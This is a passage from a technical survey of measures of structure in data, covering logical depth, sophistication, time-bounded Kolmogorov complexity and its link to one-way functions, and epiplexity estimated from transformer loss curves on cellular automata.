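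The theorem gives another way to trace the curve that shortest codes and typicality share. The shortest program that prints x within B(i) steps is about as long as the best two-part code whose model takes i bits. The 300-bit description of the string u from the previous section takes about as long to run as the slowest 300-bit program. Any program that prints u much sooner must be about 900 bits long. Bédard explains that depth and sophistication agree because looking up an index is fast, so all the slow computation in a two-part code happens in the model.

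Koppel announced an equivalence of this kind for infinite strings in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* (1987). Antunes objected in *Useful Information* (2002) that the proof was wrong and that Koppel had changed the definition of depth by admitting only functions that halt on every input. In their later paper, Antunes and colleagues credit Koppel with the infinite case under the changed definition and prove the finite case for ordinary running time.

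### What the logarithmic margin hides

Logical depth and sophistication agree as curves over the significance level, rather than as single numbers. Antunes and colleagues show that this agreement needs more than a constant margin in the significance level. One reason is that the point where a k-bit code divides into p and d itself carries about log k bits of information. Using programs that mark their own end removes this problem, but even then, for infinitely many strings, sophistication at a given significance level exceeds the converted depth of the shortest program by a fixed fraction of the string's length. A slightly larger margin restores the agreement.

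The choice between finite sets and probability distributions as models also matters more than the margin suggests when the object's length is not fixed beforehand. *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (Vovk, 2026) estimates the probability that, in this setting, a random program produces an object that is not typical of any model of at most α bits. This probability is roughly 2^−α if the models are distributions, but if they are finite sets, it falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. A set S has a single size, and an object typical of it has complexity close to K(S) + log|S|, so a simple set can suit only objects whose complexity is a number with a short description. A distribution can spread its weight over objects of many sizes. For strings of known length n, stating the number K(x) takes at most about log n bits, so the difference fits inside the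 margin of the equivalence theorem.

### When other information is available

Logical depth and sophistication both have conditional versions, which describe the structure of y for someone who already has z. Bédard found that these versions can differ by much more than a logarithmic term.

The disagreement comes from information about halting. Ω is the probability that a random program halts, and the first a binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to a bits halt. Given those digits as z, a program of b bits can run about as long as the slowest halting program of a + b bits without z. Conditional sophistication counts only the b bits of the program, whereas conditional depth, converted to bits with the ordinary Busy Beaver function, counts a + b.

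Bédard's main example is an antistochastic string, which has only crude models until a model may use as many bits as the string's full complexity. A 1,000-bit string of this kind with a complexity of 600 can be cut into halves x and y. Each half is incompressible on its own, so its sophistication and depth are near zero. Together, the halves score about 600 on both measures. Given x, y has a sophistication of about 100 bits but a converted depth of about 600, because a 100-bit program can rebuild y from x but has to run as long as the slowest 600-bit program.

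If the relevant curves end in a clear drop, the converted depth of a pair (x, y) is about the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y given x. Bédard recovers the deterministic slow-growth law from this rule. If x is shallow and y is deep, then y must be deep given x, so no short, fast program can have produced y from x. The corresponding rule for sophistication also needs a correction for the halting information in x. When x has no such information, the correction disappears and the two conditional measures agree again.

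### Long computations that score near zero

The conversion that makes the theorem possible also removes most of what people mean by a long computation. The table compares five strings, each with N = 2ⁿ − 1 bits, which is the number of programs shorter than n bits. Its entries are approximate and omit constants. For n = 1,000, log n is about 10.

| String | Complexity | Sophistication | Depth in steps | Converted depth |
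|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | log n | log n | about N | log n |
| Coin tosses | N | log n | about N | log n |
| First N binary digits of π | log n | log n | a small power of N | log n |
| First string that no program shorter than N bits prints within 2ᴺ steps | log n | log n | more than 2ᴺ | log n |
| Halting bits: 1 for each program shorter than n bits that halts, 0 for the rest | n | n | beyond any computable function of n | n |

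Semenov and colleagues use strings like the fourth to make Kolmogorov's 1965 remark precise. The description of such a string consists of n and instructions for the search, which runs every program shorter than N bits for 2ᴺ steps. None of these programs can produce the string in less time, so it is extremely deep at almost every significance level. But 2ᴺ is easy to describe, so the inverse Busy Beaver function reduces this depth to about log n bits.

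Antunes and colleagues give the halting bits as an example of a string with very complicated structure. An n-bit number, the count of programs that halt, is enough to reconstruct the bits. Running all the programs until that many have halted shows which ones halt, and the rest run forever. The count is nearly incompressible and therefore shallow. It holds the same information as the halting bits, but computing the bits from it takes a Busy Beaver amount of time, so the slow-growth law still holds. The theorem's stated margin, a multiple of log N, is as large as n for strings of this length. The bound in the last row relies on the first half of the proof, where the margin is only about log n because the programs involved have only about n bits.

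The fourth string would have low sophistication in any case, because its complexity is low. Strings full of incidental detail can also have low sophistication. The library in the previous section, for example, could have a very large depth in steps and still almost no sophistication, because sophistication doesn't limit how long the model runs. Finzi and colleagues note that many complex objects become simple when computing time is unlimited. For strings that still have high sophistication, the running time of the best program grows faster than any computable function of that sophistication.

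Training and running a neural network are also bounded computations, so neither can add much sophistication. If the training data have almost none, as the previous section's argument about random processes suggests, then any behavior the network learns from them has almost none either. For the simulated mouse, running to the corner and running to the cheese would both have near-zero sophistication, even if one takes far more steps to compute.

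## Where do the measures fail to be objective or computable?

If everything a network can learn has almost no sophistication, the definition may be at fault. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, argue that many published definitions are unsound and that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively. Kolmogorov complexity can reasonably be considered a property of the data, because switching programming languages changes it by at most a constant. In the slides for a talk on the same work, *The problem of Sophistication*, they require sophistication to meet the same standard, to measure structure, and to have no upper limit. They found serious problems with every definition published by then.

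### A model that fits everything

Bloem and colleagues use "underfitting" for a model that leaves too much of the structure to the index. The extreme case is the interpreter, which most definitions exclude by requiring the model to halt on every input. Bloem and colleagues get around that requirement with an interpreter that stops each program after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at 4 has more digits than anyone could write down. This timed interpreter always halts, so the definitions allow it, yet it works just like an ordinary interpreter for any program with a practical running time.

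Suppose the timed interpreter takes 500 bits to describe. The interpreter and a film's shortest program then form a two-part code for the film, with a total length of K(x) + 500 bits. At any significance level of 500 or more, the film's sophistication is at most 500 bits, whatever its content. At lower levels, its sophistication depends on the programming language, because a language can include the timed interpreter as a built-in command of a few bits. Bloem and colleagues show that in some languages the timed interpreter determines the sophistication of every ordinary string. The film's faces, dialogue and plot are all encoded in the shortest program, which doesn't count toward sophistication. Only structure that would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack raises the score.

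### A model that contains everything

The opposite failure is overfitting, in which the model absorbs the noise. The model that contains only x is usually rejected in favor of a shorter model whose total description length is about as good. But Bloem and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of bits, there are general-purpose machines on which every model except the single-string ones takes that many extra bits to describe.

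Suppose the surcharge is 50 bits and the significance level is 20 bits. For a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, the model "all 1,000-bit strings" then gives a total about 50 bits above K(x), so it doesn't qualify. Only the single-string model does, which gives the record a sophistication of about 1,000 bits even though it is pure noise. On an ordinary machine, its sophistication is about 10 bits.

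A few definitions have a cruder flaw. They split the shortest program for x into a first part that specifies a machine and a second part that supplies the machine's input, then count the bits in the first part. Bloem and colleagues describe a general-purpose machine that specifies other machines by long runs of zeros. A model that normally takes 400 bits would need more zeros than the observable universe could store. Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes, because a program can specify one efficient machine and do everything else inside it, but the length of the first part no longer measures anything. Measuring the model by its own Kolmogorov complexity fixes this flaw but doesn't prevent underfitting or overfitting.

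### A curve instead of a number

Overfitting arises because the significance level is a sharp cutoff. A model just inside it counts fully, and a model just outside it doesn't count at all. Antunes and colleagues prove that almost everything can depend on the cutoff. For some constant e and every large enough c, there are infinitely many strings x with

soph_c(x) − soph_{c + e log c}(x) ≥ ¾|x|,

where |x| is the length of x. A slightly larger tolerance removes three quarters of the string's length from its sophistication. The proof also works for any fraction below 1, with a somewhat larger second tolerance.

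*m-sophistication*, an earlier paper by coauthor Bruno Bauwens, sketches how such a string arises. Suppose the shortest program for a million-bit string is 40 bits shorter than the string itself, and any program that saves even one bit runs for almost as long as the slowest million-bit program. At a significance level of 10, a program that just prints the string is too long to count, so the string scores close to a million. At a level of 40, the printing program counts, and the score falls to almost nothing. The theory gives no reason to prefer 10 to 40. But an experiment is very unlikely to produce this or any other highly sophisticated string.

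Antunes and colleagues conclude that the sophistication of a string is a function of the significance level c. The function is much more stable than its individual values. Switching machines changes K(x) and the length of every model by at most a constant, so it shifts the curve by at most a constant along each axis. With the 50 extra bits, the curve for the coin tosses drops at a significance level of 50 instead of near zero, and it ends at about 60 bits instead of 10. Antunes and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for logical depth after conversion into bits. Coarse sophistication, which adds the significance level to the score, gives a single number with the same stability. The extra bits raise it by at most about 100 bits.

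Reporting the whole curve therefore deals with overfitting, and it reduces the instability theorem to the observation that some curves drop sharply. It does little about underfitting. The timed interpreter keeps the curve of every ordinary string below 500 bits from level 500 onward, and a change of language can create or erase any feature before that level. For strings of a million bits, the curves are objective, but they all look like the same flat line near zero and so don't distinguish a film from static.

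Bloem and colleagues suspect that two-part codes cannot unambiguously separate structure from incidental detail. They call their arguments for this claim informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

### What counts as noise

In 2003 the philosopher James McAllister raised a related objection to effective complexity, Gell-Mann and Lloyd's measure. He argued that a data set has no unique effective complexity, because investigators with different interests treat different parts of it as noise. Hourly temperatures at a weather station, for example, follow a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and slower changes in the climate. A climatologist would average out the daily cycle as noise, but a gardener worried about frost needs it.

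Under the formal definitions, a regularity belongs in the model if including it shortens the total code. In a long enough record, all three patterns do this, so all three belong in the model. Kolmogorov's structure function also covers the coarser descriptions, since it gives the best available fit at every model length. Vereshchagin and Vitányi argue that the whole curve captures all the statistical properties of the data. But the climatologist still has to choose a point on the curve, and that choice depends on the model's purpose, which can't be inferred from the temperatures.

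The choice can also come earlier, when someone encodes an object as bits. *Representation and Measure of Structural Information* (2007) gives the example of a point in the plane, whose coordinates can hold an unlimited amount of information in their later digits. Whoever encodes the point has to specify which information to ignore, but can't simply delete it, because it may be needed to find the regularities. The invariance theorem limits how much K can change when the programming language changes, but it doesn't cover changes in what the string records.

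### Which quantities can be approached

Even with the encoding, the language and the significance level fixed, no algorithm can compute K(x) for every string x. A parallel search like the one for models can approach K(x) from above by recording the length of the shortest program that has printed x so far. The estimate eventually equals K(x), but there is no general way to know when, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. A function that can be approximated from above like this is called upper semicomputable, and one that can be approximated from below is called lower semicomputable.

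Logical depth, measured in steps, can be approximated from below. At each stage, the estimate is the running time of the fastest known program within c bits of the current estimate of K(x). When the estimate of K(x) falls, some fast programs stop qualifying, so the depth estimate can only rise. One can therefore prove that some strings are deep. The depth of x exceeds s steps exactly when some program for x is more than c bits shorter than every program that prints x within s steps, and a finite search can check all the programs that run for at most s steps. Proving that a string is shallow is impossible in general, because a file that looks like random coin tosses might be the output of a short program that runs for a thousand years.

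Estimates of sophistication can rise or fall as the search continues. Finding a shorter description of a simple model lowers the estimate. Finding a shorter program for x tightens the limit on the total length, which may rule out the current model and raise the estimate. Estimates of depth converted into bits can also rise or fall. The number of steps can only rise as the search continues, which can raise the estimate, but finding a shorter program that runs for that many steps lowers it.

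Bauwens asks whether a one-sided approximation is possible if large errors are allowed. His variant, m-sophistication, is a form of logical depth that measures time by progress in approximating the halting probability Ω. A computer approximates Ω from below, and tₖ is the time at which it has the first k binary digits right. The m-sophistication of x is the smallest k for which some program at most c bits longer than the shortest prints x by time tₖ. Up to small terms, it lies between coarse sophistication and sophistication. Computable estimates converge to it, but they can go up as well as down.

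Bauwens proves that no upper or lower semicomputable function approximates either m-sophistication or coarse sophistication with an error of at most

k − 2 log k + O(1),

where k is the true value and O(1) stands for a constant. If k is 1,000, the permitted error is about 980 bits, give or take that constant. Always answering zero has an error of 1,000. A one-sided approximation therefore can't be guaranteed to do much better than answering zero.

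No procedure can compute rising estimates that converge to the coarse sophistication of every string. Suppose a procedure could certify that the coarse sophistication of certain strings exceeds a million bits. A short program could run it on all strings in parallel and print the first one it certifies. That string would then have a program of perhaps a few thousand bits, including the procedure itself. But sophistication can't exceed the length of a string's shortest program by more than a constant, so the certificate would be false. The result concerns guarantees that hold for all strings, so an estimator could still work well on data from a restricted family of sources.

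### Why nobody can prove that a given string is sophisticated

Gregory Chaitin applied the same argument to mathematical proof in the 1970s. He proved an incompleteness theorem: for each consistent formal system with axioms and rules that a computer can check, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x.

Suppose a proof checker for the system takes 5,000 bits. A program could go through all possible proofs in order of length, stop at the first one that concludes "K(x) > 10,000" for some string x, and print that string. The program needs the proof checker, the number 10,000 and a few instructions, which together come to less than 6,000 bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that supposedly has no program of 10,000 bits or fewer. So the system contains no such proof, even though the statement is true of almost every string of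 20,000 bits. Adding axioms can raise the limit on how much complexity the system can prove, but the new system has a limit too.

Finzi and colleagues use this theorem to explain why nobody can exhibit a string and prove that it is highly sophisticated. High sophistication implies high Kolmogorov complexity, so a proof of high sophistication would also prove high Kolmogorov complexity. One can still prove that a string defined in a certain way is sophisticated, such as the first string that no simple, small set contains. But if the limits on the sets' complexity and size are large enough, no proof can establish what the bits of that string are.

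Low sophistication is just as hard to prove for a string whose shortest program is long. The proof would have to show that a two-part code with a short model is nearly as short as K(x), which requires a lower bound on K(x). If we know how the string was made, probability can take the place of proof. Someone who has just tossed a fair coin a million times knows that the chance that the record can be compressed by 20 bits is less than one in a million. We can't make this argument for a string of unknown origin.

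### Adding a time limit

The measures are uncomputable because some programs might run forever, and a time limit removes this obstacle. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the n-bit string x within t(n) steps, where t(n) might be n². A computer can find Kᵗ(x) by running every program up to about n bits long for t(n) steps. Time-bounded versions of sophistication and depth can be computed in a similar way. But for a string of only 100 bits, there are more than 10³⁰ programs to try.

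Nobody knows whether a much faster method of computing Kᵗ(x) exists. It is easy to check that a given program has at most k bits and prints x within the time limit, so deciding whether Kᵗ(x) is at most k is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P = NP, there is a reasonably fast algorithm for Kᵗ, so a proof that no such algorithm exists would also prove that P ≠ NP.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average if and only if one-way functions exist, which is a basic assumption of cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. "Mildly hard" means that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings,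 for some fixed polynomial p. The time limit t can be any polynomial that exceeds n by at least a small constant factor.

The construction of a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ uses a function whose input is a number l and a string of bits. The function runs the first l bits as a program for t(n) steps and outputs l together with the result. Anyone who could invert it could find Kᵗ(x) by looking for a program of length 1, then 2, and so on, until the inversion succeeds. However, the inverter only has to work on the outputs of random programs, whereas Kᵗ has to be computed for random strings. Every n-bit string has a program of about n bits that prints it, so its chance of appearing as an output is at least about 2⁻ⁿ/n, which is at most about n times smaller than its chance under coin tossing. An inverter that fails rarely enough on outputs therefore also fails rarely on random strings.

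The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function. Its outputs have short, fast programs and true coin tosses almost never do, so an efficient algorithm for Kᵗ would distinguish the two. But the algorithm may make mistakes on a small fraction of strings, which could include most of the generator's outputs. Liu and Pass therefore had to design a generator whose outputs make up too large a share of all strings for this to happen.

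The theorem concerns strings drawn uniformly at random. A rough answer is easy for most of these, since always answering n gives an error of at most about 20 bits on all but about one string in a million. It is hard to recognize the rare strings that look random but have a short program, and a measure meant to separate structure from noise would need to do exactly that.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

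P ≠ NP would only rule out polynomial-time algorithms for the hardest problems in NP. Researchers who wanted sharper estimates often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables, for some constant c > 0.

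OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, and which also counts the solutions. Lance Fortnow, who worked with Antunes on sophistication, explains the OpenAI result on his blog, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

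2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The improvement grows very slowly with the number of variables. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent reaches n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use in practice.

For Kᵗ, the effect depends on the time limit. Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that covers every problem for which a machine can guess and check a solution in T steps. An ordinary algorithm can solve such a problem in time

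2^O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T)).

If t(n) is a fixed multiple of n, then so is T, and for very long strings this bound is lower than the 2ⁿ or so steps needed to try every program. If t(n) is n² or more, the exponent in the bound is larger than n, so trying every program is still faster. Other NP problems have a similar limitation. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't help with the traveling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

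Liu and Pass's theorem doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so it still holds. One-way functions may still exist, because they only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms, and the new running time is far above any polynomial. The refutation does weaken candidates in which every output bit depends on at most k input bits, for some fixed k. Inverting such a function is the same type of problem as 3-SAT, but with k variables in each condition, and OpenAI's algorithm can also do this in 2^o(n) steps.

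Whether P = NP is still an open question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He adds that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about. Similarly, Kᵗ could be infeasible to compute in general but easy to estimate for many real data sets.

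### What a compressor bounds

Most practical estimates of complexity come from a compressor such as gzip. The size of the compressed file plus the length of the decompression program is an upper bound on K(x). Since gzip decompresses quickly, this is also an upper bound on Kᵗ(x) for modest time limits, but it gives no lower bound on either. Gzip looks for repetitions within the last 32 kilobytes and gives shorter codes to frequent symbols. Two copies of the same random 100-kilobyte file therefore compress to about 200 kilobytes, although a program of slightly more than 100 kilobytes could print both. The binary digits of π hardly compress at all, although a short program can print them. So if gzip shrinks one file more than another of the same size, the first doesn't necessarily have the lower Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of 128 bits, such as the full list of a small network's answers,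 the bound is useless because the decompression program is much longer than the string.

K(x) is an upper bound on sophistication, so compressed size also gives one. If gzip reduces a file to 1,000 bits, the file's sophistication is at most 1,000 bits plus the length of the decompression program. A large compressed size gives almost no information about sophistication, since the original file could be a record of coin tosses or a string that is nearly all structure. The compressed file also acts as a fast program for x, but this shows that x is logically shallow only if the compressed file is within c bits of the shortest program for x, which nobody can prove for long strings.

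Estimating sophistication requires splitting a description into a model and an index, which gzip doesn't do. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* points out that even an approximation involves two linked searches, one for a model and one for the best way to specify the data given that model. In its simulation of cream mixing into coffee, the paper uses a simpler substitute, the gzipped size of the picture after it has been blurred to remove fine detail. This gives a low score to both the separated and the fully mixed cup, as intended, but it isn't fully objective, because someone has to choose the width of the blur, which determines what counts as noise.

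According to *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), practical estimates of sophistication often rely on rules for choosing among statistical models, such as MDL or the Akaike information criterion. The Akaike criterion penalizes each adjustable parameter, but the number of parameters can be a poor guide to how flexible a model is. Shalizi, in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, notes that some one-parameter families have infinite VC dimension, meaning they can reproduce every possible yes-or-no labeling of arbitrarily large sets of points. MDL avoids this mistake by counting the bits needed to state the parameter. In practice, though, both rules compare only the models someone has listed, so the estimate of sophistication depends on that list.

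## How much structure can a learner with limited computing time extract?

Sophistication lets a model run for any length of time, which no real learner can do. Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit does not solve this problem. With the limit, a two-part code counts as short if its length is close to Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within the limit. A timed interpreter like the one in Bloem and colleagues' argument can then serve as the model for every string. That interpreter needed an astronomically large limit to cover ordinary strings, but here an everyday limit is enough to cover all strings. Once the significance level covers the interpreter's length, no string's time-limited sophistication exceeds that length.

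### Earlier attempts

Vereshchagin and Shen quote the original definition of computational depth as the difference between time-bounded and ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ(x) − K(x). This is the number of bits by which the shortest description of x could shrink if its running time were unlimited. In *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008), Antunes, Souto and colleagues derive a quantitative relation between computational depth and logical depth.

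A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses both have a computational depth near zero. The first string that no program shorter than N bits prints within 2ᴺ steps has a depth of almost N for any time limit up to 2ᴺ, because the short programs that print it all take too long. But a learner with that time limit would find no pattern in this string. Computational depth therefore measures the structure that a limited learner misses, rather than the structure it can find.

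In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette wanted a measure of complexity that matches what people see when cream mixes into coffee. Entropy increases throughout the mixing, but the complexity of the picture rises and then falls, because the separated and fully mixed cups are both easy to describe. Sophistication does not follow this pattern, because a short program with unlimited time could reproduce the swirls from the laws of motion and some random starting data.

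### Two parts of a time-limited code

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", in January 2026. In their definition, the learner's computing time determines what counts as noise. They define epiplexity for a random variable X, usually a whole dataset from some source, rather than for a single string. A model is a program P that can do two things within T(n) steps, where n is the length of the data in bits. It can calculate the probability of any n-bit string, and it can draw random strings with those probabilities. Among all such programs, P* is the one that minimizes

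|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E denotes an average over the source. The second term is the average number of bits that the data take to encode with the model's help. The two parts of the minimum are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, the number of bits of structure in the best model within the budget. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that this model leaves unpredicted.

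The timed interpreter is no longer a problem. It could draw samples quickly by running random programs, but it would have to add up the contributions of all the programs that print a given string to calculate that string's probability, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

A record of n coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and an epiplexity of only a few bits, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A source that prints either 010101… or 101010… has very low entropy and very low epiplexity. Epiplexity usually grows with the dataset. For example, a regularity that takes 1,000 bits to state and saves one bit per thousand words belongs in the best model only when the dataset has more than a million words.

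The sum of the two parts obeys some simple inequalities. If H(X) is the Shannon entropy, the lowest average code length that any method can achieve, then

H(X) ≤ S_T(X) + H_T(X) ≤ n + c

for some constant c. The upper limit holds because the model that gives all strings equal probability is always available. A larger time limit can only reduce the sum, since every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. The epiplexity by itself can go up or down. If short, fast programs can both carry out and undo a transformation of the data, the transformation can add only about the length of these programs to the sum.

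The split between model and noise is less stable than their total length. Suppose a 5,000-bit model leaves 5,000 bits of noise and a 1,000-bit model leaves 9,020. The longer model gives a total that is 20 bits smaller, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits. In a programming language that needs 30 more bits for the longer model only, the shorter model gives the smaller total, and the epiplexity is 1,000 bits. Sophistication has the same problem at a fixed significance level.

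### Pseudorandom data count as noise

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit random seed into a million bits. Both K and Kᵗ of the output are at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. But to a learner without the seed, the output looks like a million bits of noise.

Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy match the learner's view. Let G be the n-bit output of a generator with a random seed. Let ε be the largest difference between the probability that an efficient test accepts G and the probability that it accepts true coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial time limit,

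n − 2 − nε < H_T(G) ≤ n + c and S_T(G) ≤ c + nε.

For a secure generator, ε shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in the length of the seed, so nε is negligible.

The proof turns any model P into a test. A string passes if P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which means P saves at least t of the n bits. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, and a record of coin tosses passes with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output passes with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Adding these limits for t = 1, 2, …, n gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε bits. So no fast model can do much better than the model that gives all strings equal probability. Since that model takes only c bits to state, the best model can't be much longer.

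This result requires averaging over seeds. If the seed is fixed, X is a single string, and a program containing the seed and the generator can print it. For most seeds, the epiplexity is then at least about the seed's length and the time-bounded entropy is about zero, even though no efficient learner could find the seed. This happens because the definition limits the time to run a model but not the time to find it.

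*The program is still there* (2026) proves that this difference can be large if one-way functions exist. Some strings of N bits have a fast program of about √N bits, yet no polynomial-time search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a program of N/2 bits. When N is a million, these lengths are about 1,000 and 500,000 bits. The epiplexity of a dataset therefore depends on which source someone assumes it came from.

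### A weak guarantee that structure exists

Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit if one-way functions exist. Their proof uses a pseudorandom function, which is quick to compute and has a secret key of m bits. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random ones. The data source draws a random m-bit input and prints it, followed by the function's output, which is more than 4m bits long.

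A model that contains the key predicts the output perfectly, so it needs about m bits for the key and m bits for the input. A shorter model might do well for some keys, but only a negligible fraction, since otherwise it would work as a test. At most about 2m programs have log₂ m bits or fewer, so even together they do well for only a negligible fraction of the keys. For at least one key, therefore, none of them does well, and the epiplexity is more than log₂ m bits.

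For a key of a million bits, the theorem guarantees only about 20 bits of epiplexity. The argument can't cover much longer programs, because their number would grow faster than the cryptographic assumption forces ε to shrink. A stronger assumption about ε would give a stronger guarantee. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far from the power-law growth they estimate for some natural data. The theorem's example is also an odd kind of structure, because the model that beats the short programs consists mostly of a random key, which no efficient learner could work out from the data.

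### Three cellular automata

Experiments with elementary cellular automata help show what epiplexity captures. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight combinations of these three values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

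Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. To skip each automaton's unrepresentative early behavior, they ran it for 1,000 steps from a random row before recording the starting row. They estimated the conditional forms of S_T and H_T, in which the model is given the starting row and doesn't have to predict it. The dataset had 100 million output tokens, each representing one cell.

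| Rule | Behavior | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Makes no progress | Maximal | Near zero |
| 54 | Complex, with interacting patterns | Falls slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's value, so 48 steps just shift the row by 48 places. The programs that generate the three datasets differ only in the eight bits that specify the rule, and all three perform the same amount of computation.

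These results depend on the networks used in the experiment. Simulating the whole dataset directly takes about 5 billion cell updates, whereas a transformer with a million weights needs about 200 trillion operations to process it. Any time limit that allows for the transformer would easily allow for a short simulation program that predicts every row perfectly. By the formal definition, all three datasets would therefore have low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues also allow for a version of the definition restricted to models that a given architecture and training method can reach, and their estimates are best understood as measuring that version.

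### When the short program is too slow

In another experiment, the transformers had to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54. Some predicted the final row directly, and others wrote out the row after every 4 steps, which gave them a way to carry out the simulation. The intermediate rows counted toward both running time and code length.

At small computing budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the 16-stage networks did better, and both the total length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Using 2, 4 or 8 stages never helped, probably because each stage was still too hard to predict. Finzi and colleagues think the 16-stage networks learned to apply the rule itself. They base this on the sudden drop rather than on an examination of the networks' inner workings.

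Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A network that can't apply the rule 64 times can still predict part of the result by recognizing these patterns and storing their speeds and the effects of their collisions. This information takes many more bits than the rule. With more computing time, the network can at first store more of it, but eventually no longer needs it. A learner with little computing time may therefore have to store more information than the generating program contains.

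Chess is a larger example. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program that searches every line of play would play perfectly given exponential time. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, has a network with tens of millions of weights.

A learner may also have to infer something that the generating program received as an input. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, while the reader has to work backward. They tested this by running rule 30 for 4 steps on 32 cells and hiding up to 5 of the starting cells from the network. The loss reached its theoretical minimum of one bit per hidden cell. As the number of hidden cells increased, the epiplexity grew, and the computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially, as it would if the network were trying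 every combination.

They found a similar effect with random sequences of eight symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the previous symbol. When the network received only some of these probabilities, it had to estimate the others from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than when the network received all or none of the probabilities, because it had to learn two methods instead of one.

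The order of the data can matter for the same reason. For example, a file with two large primes and their product is easier to predict if the primes come first, although its Shannon entropy is the same in both orders. Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy can differ between the two orders if a suitable one-way function exists. They also report that the order of chess records affects epiplexity.

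### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They estimate a trained network's description length by describing the training process that produced it instead of its weights. The simpler of their two methods uses prequential coding, which transmits a dataset and a trained network together.

The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses its network's probabilities to encode the first batch of data, which takes log₂ 1/P(batch) bits, and then trains the network on that batch. The receiver decodes the batch and trains its own network in the same way, so the two networks stay identical. They repeat this for every batch. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the final network, although the sender never transmitted any weights.

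Encoding each batch takes as many bits as the network's loss on that batch before training on it, so the total is the area under the loss curve. To estimate the description length of the network alone, we subtract the bits the final network would need to encode the same data. The remainder is the area between the curve and the final loss.

For example, suppose a network trains on five blocks of one million tokens, with losses of 6, 4, 3.5, 3.2 and 3 bits per token. The sender transmits 19.7 million bits. If the final network has a loss of 3 bits per token, it could encode all five blocks in 15 million bits. The difference, 4.7 million bits, is the estimated length of the network. Training on coin tosses would leave the loss curve flat and give an area of zero. A simple repeating pattern would also give a small area, because the loss would drop almost at once. The area is large only if the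 loss falls a long way over a long period of training.

Estimating epiplexity also requires choosing the size of the network and the amount of training. Training takes about six operations per weight for each training token, and encoding the dataset of interest with the trained network takes about two per weight for each encoded token. Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes and, for each computing budget, choose the size and amount of training that give the shortest total code. The table applies this method to the loss curve above, with code lengths in millions of bits.

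| Blocks of training | Final loss | Length of network | Total for a dataset of 1 million tokens | Total for a dataset of 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 22.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 19.7 |

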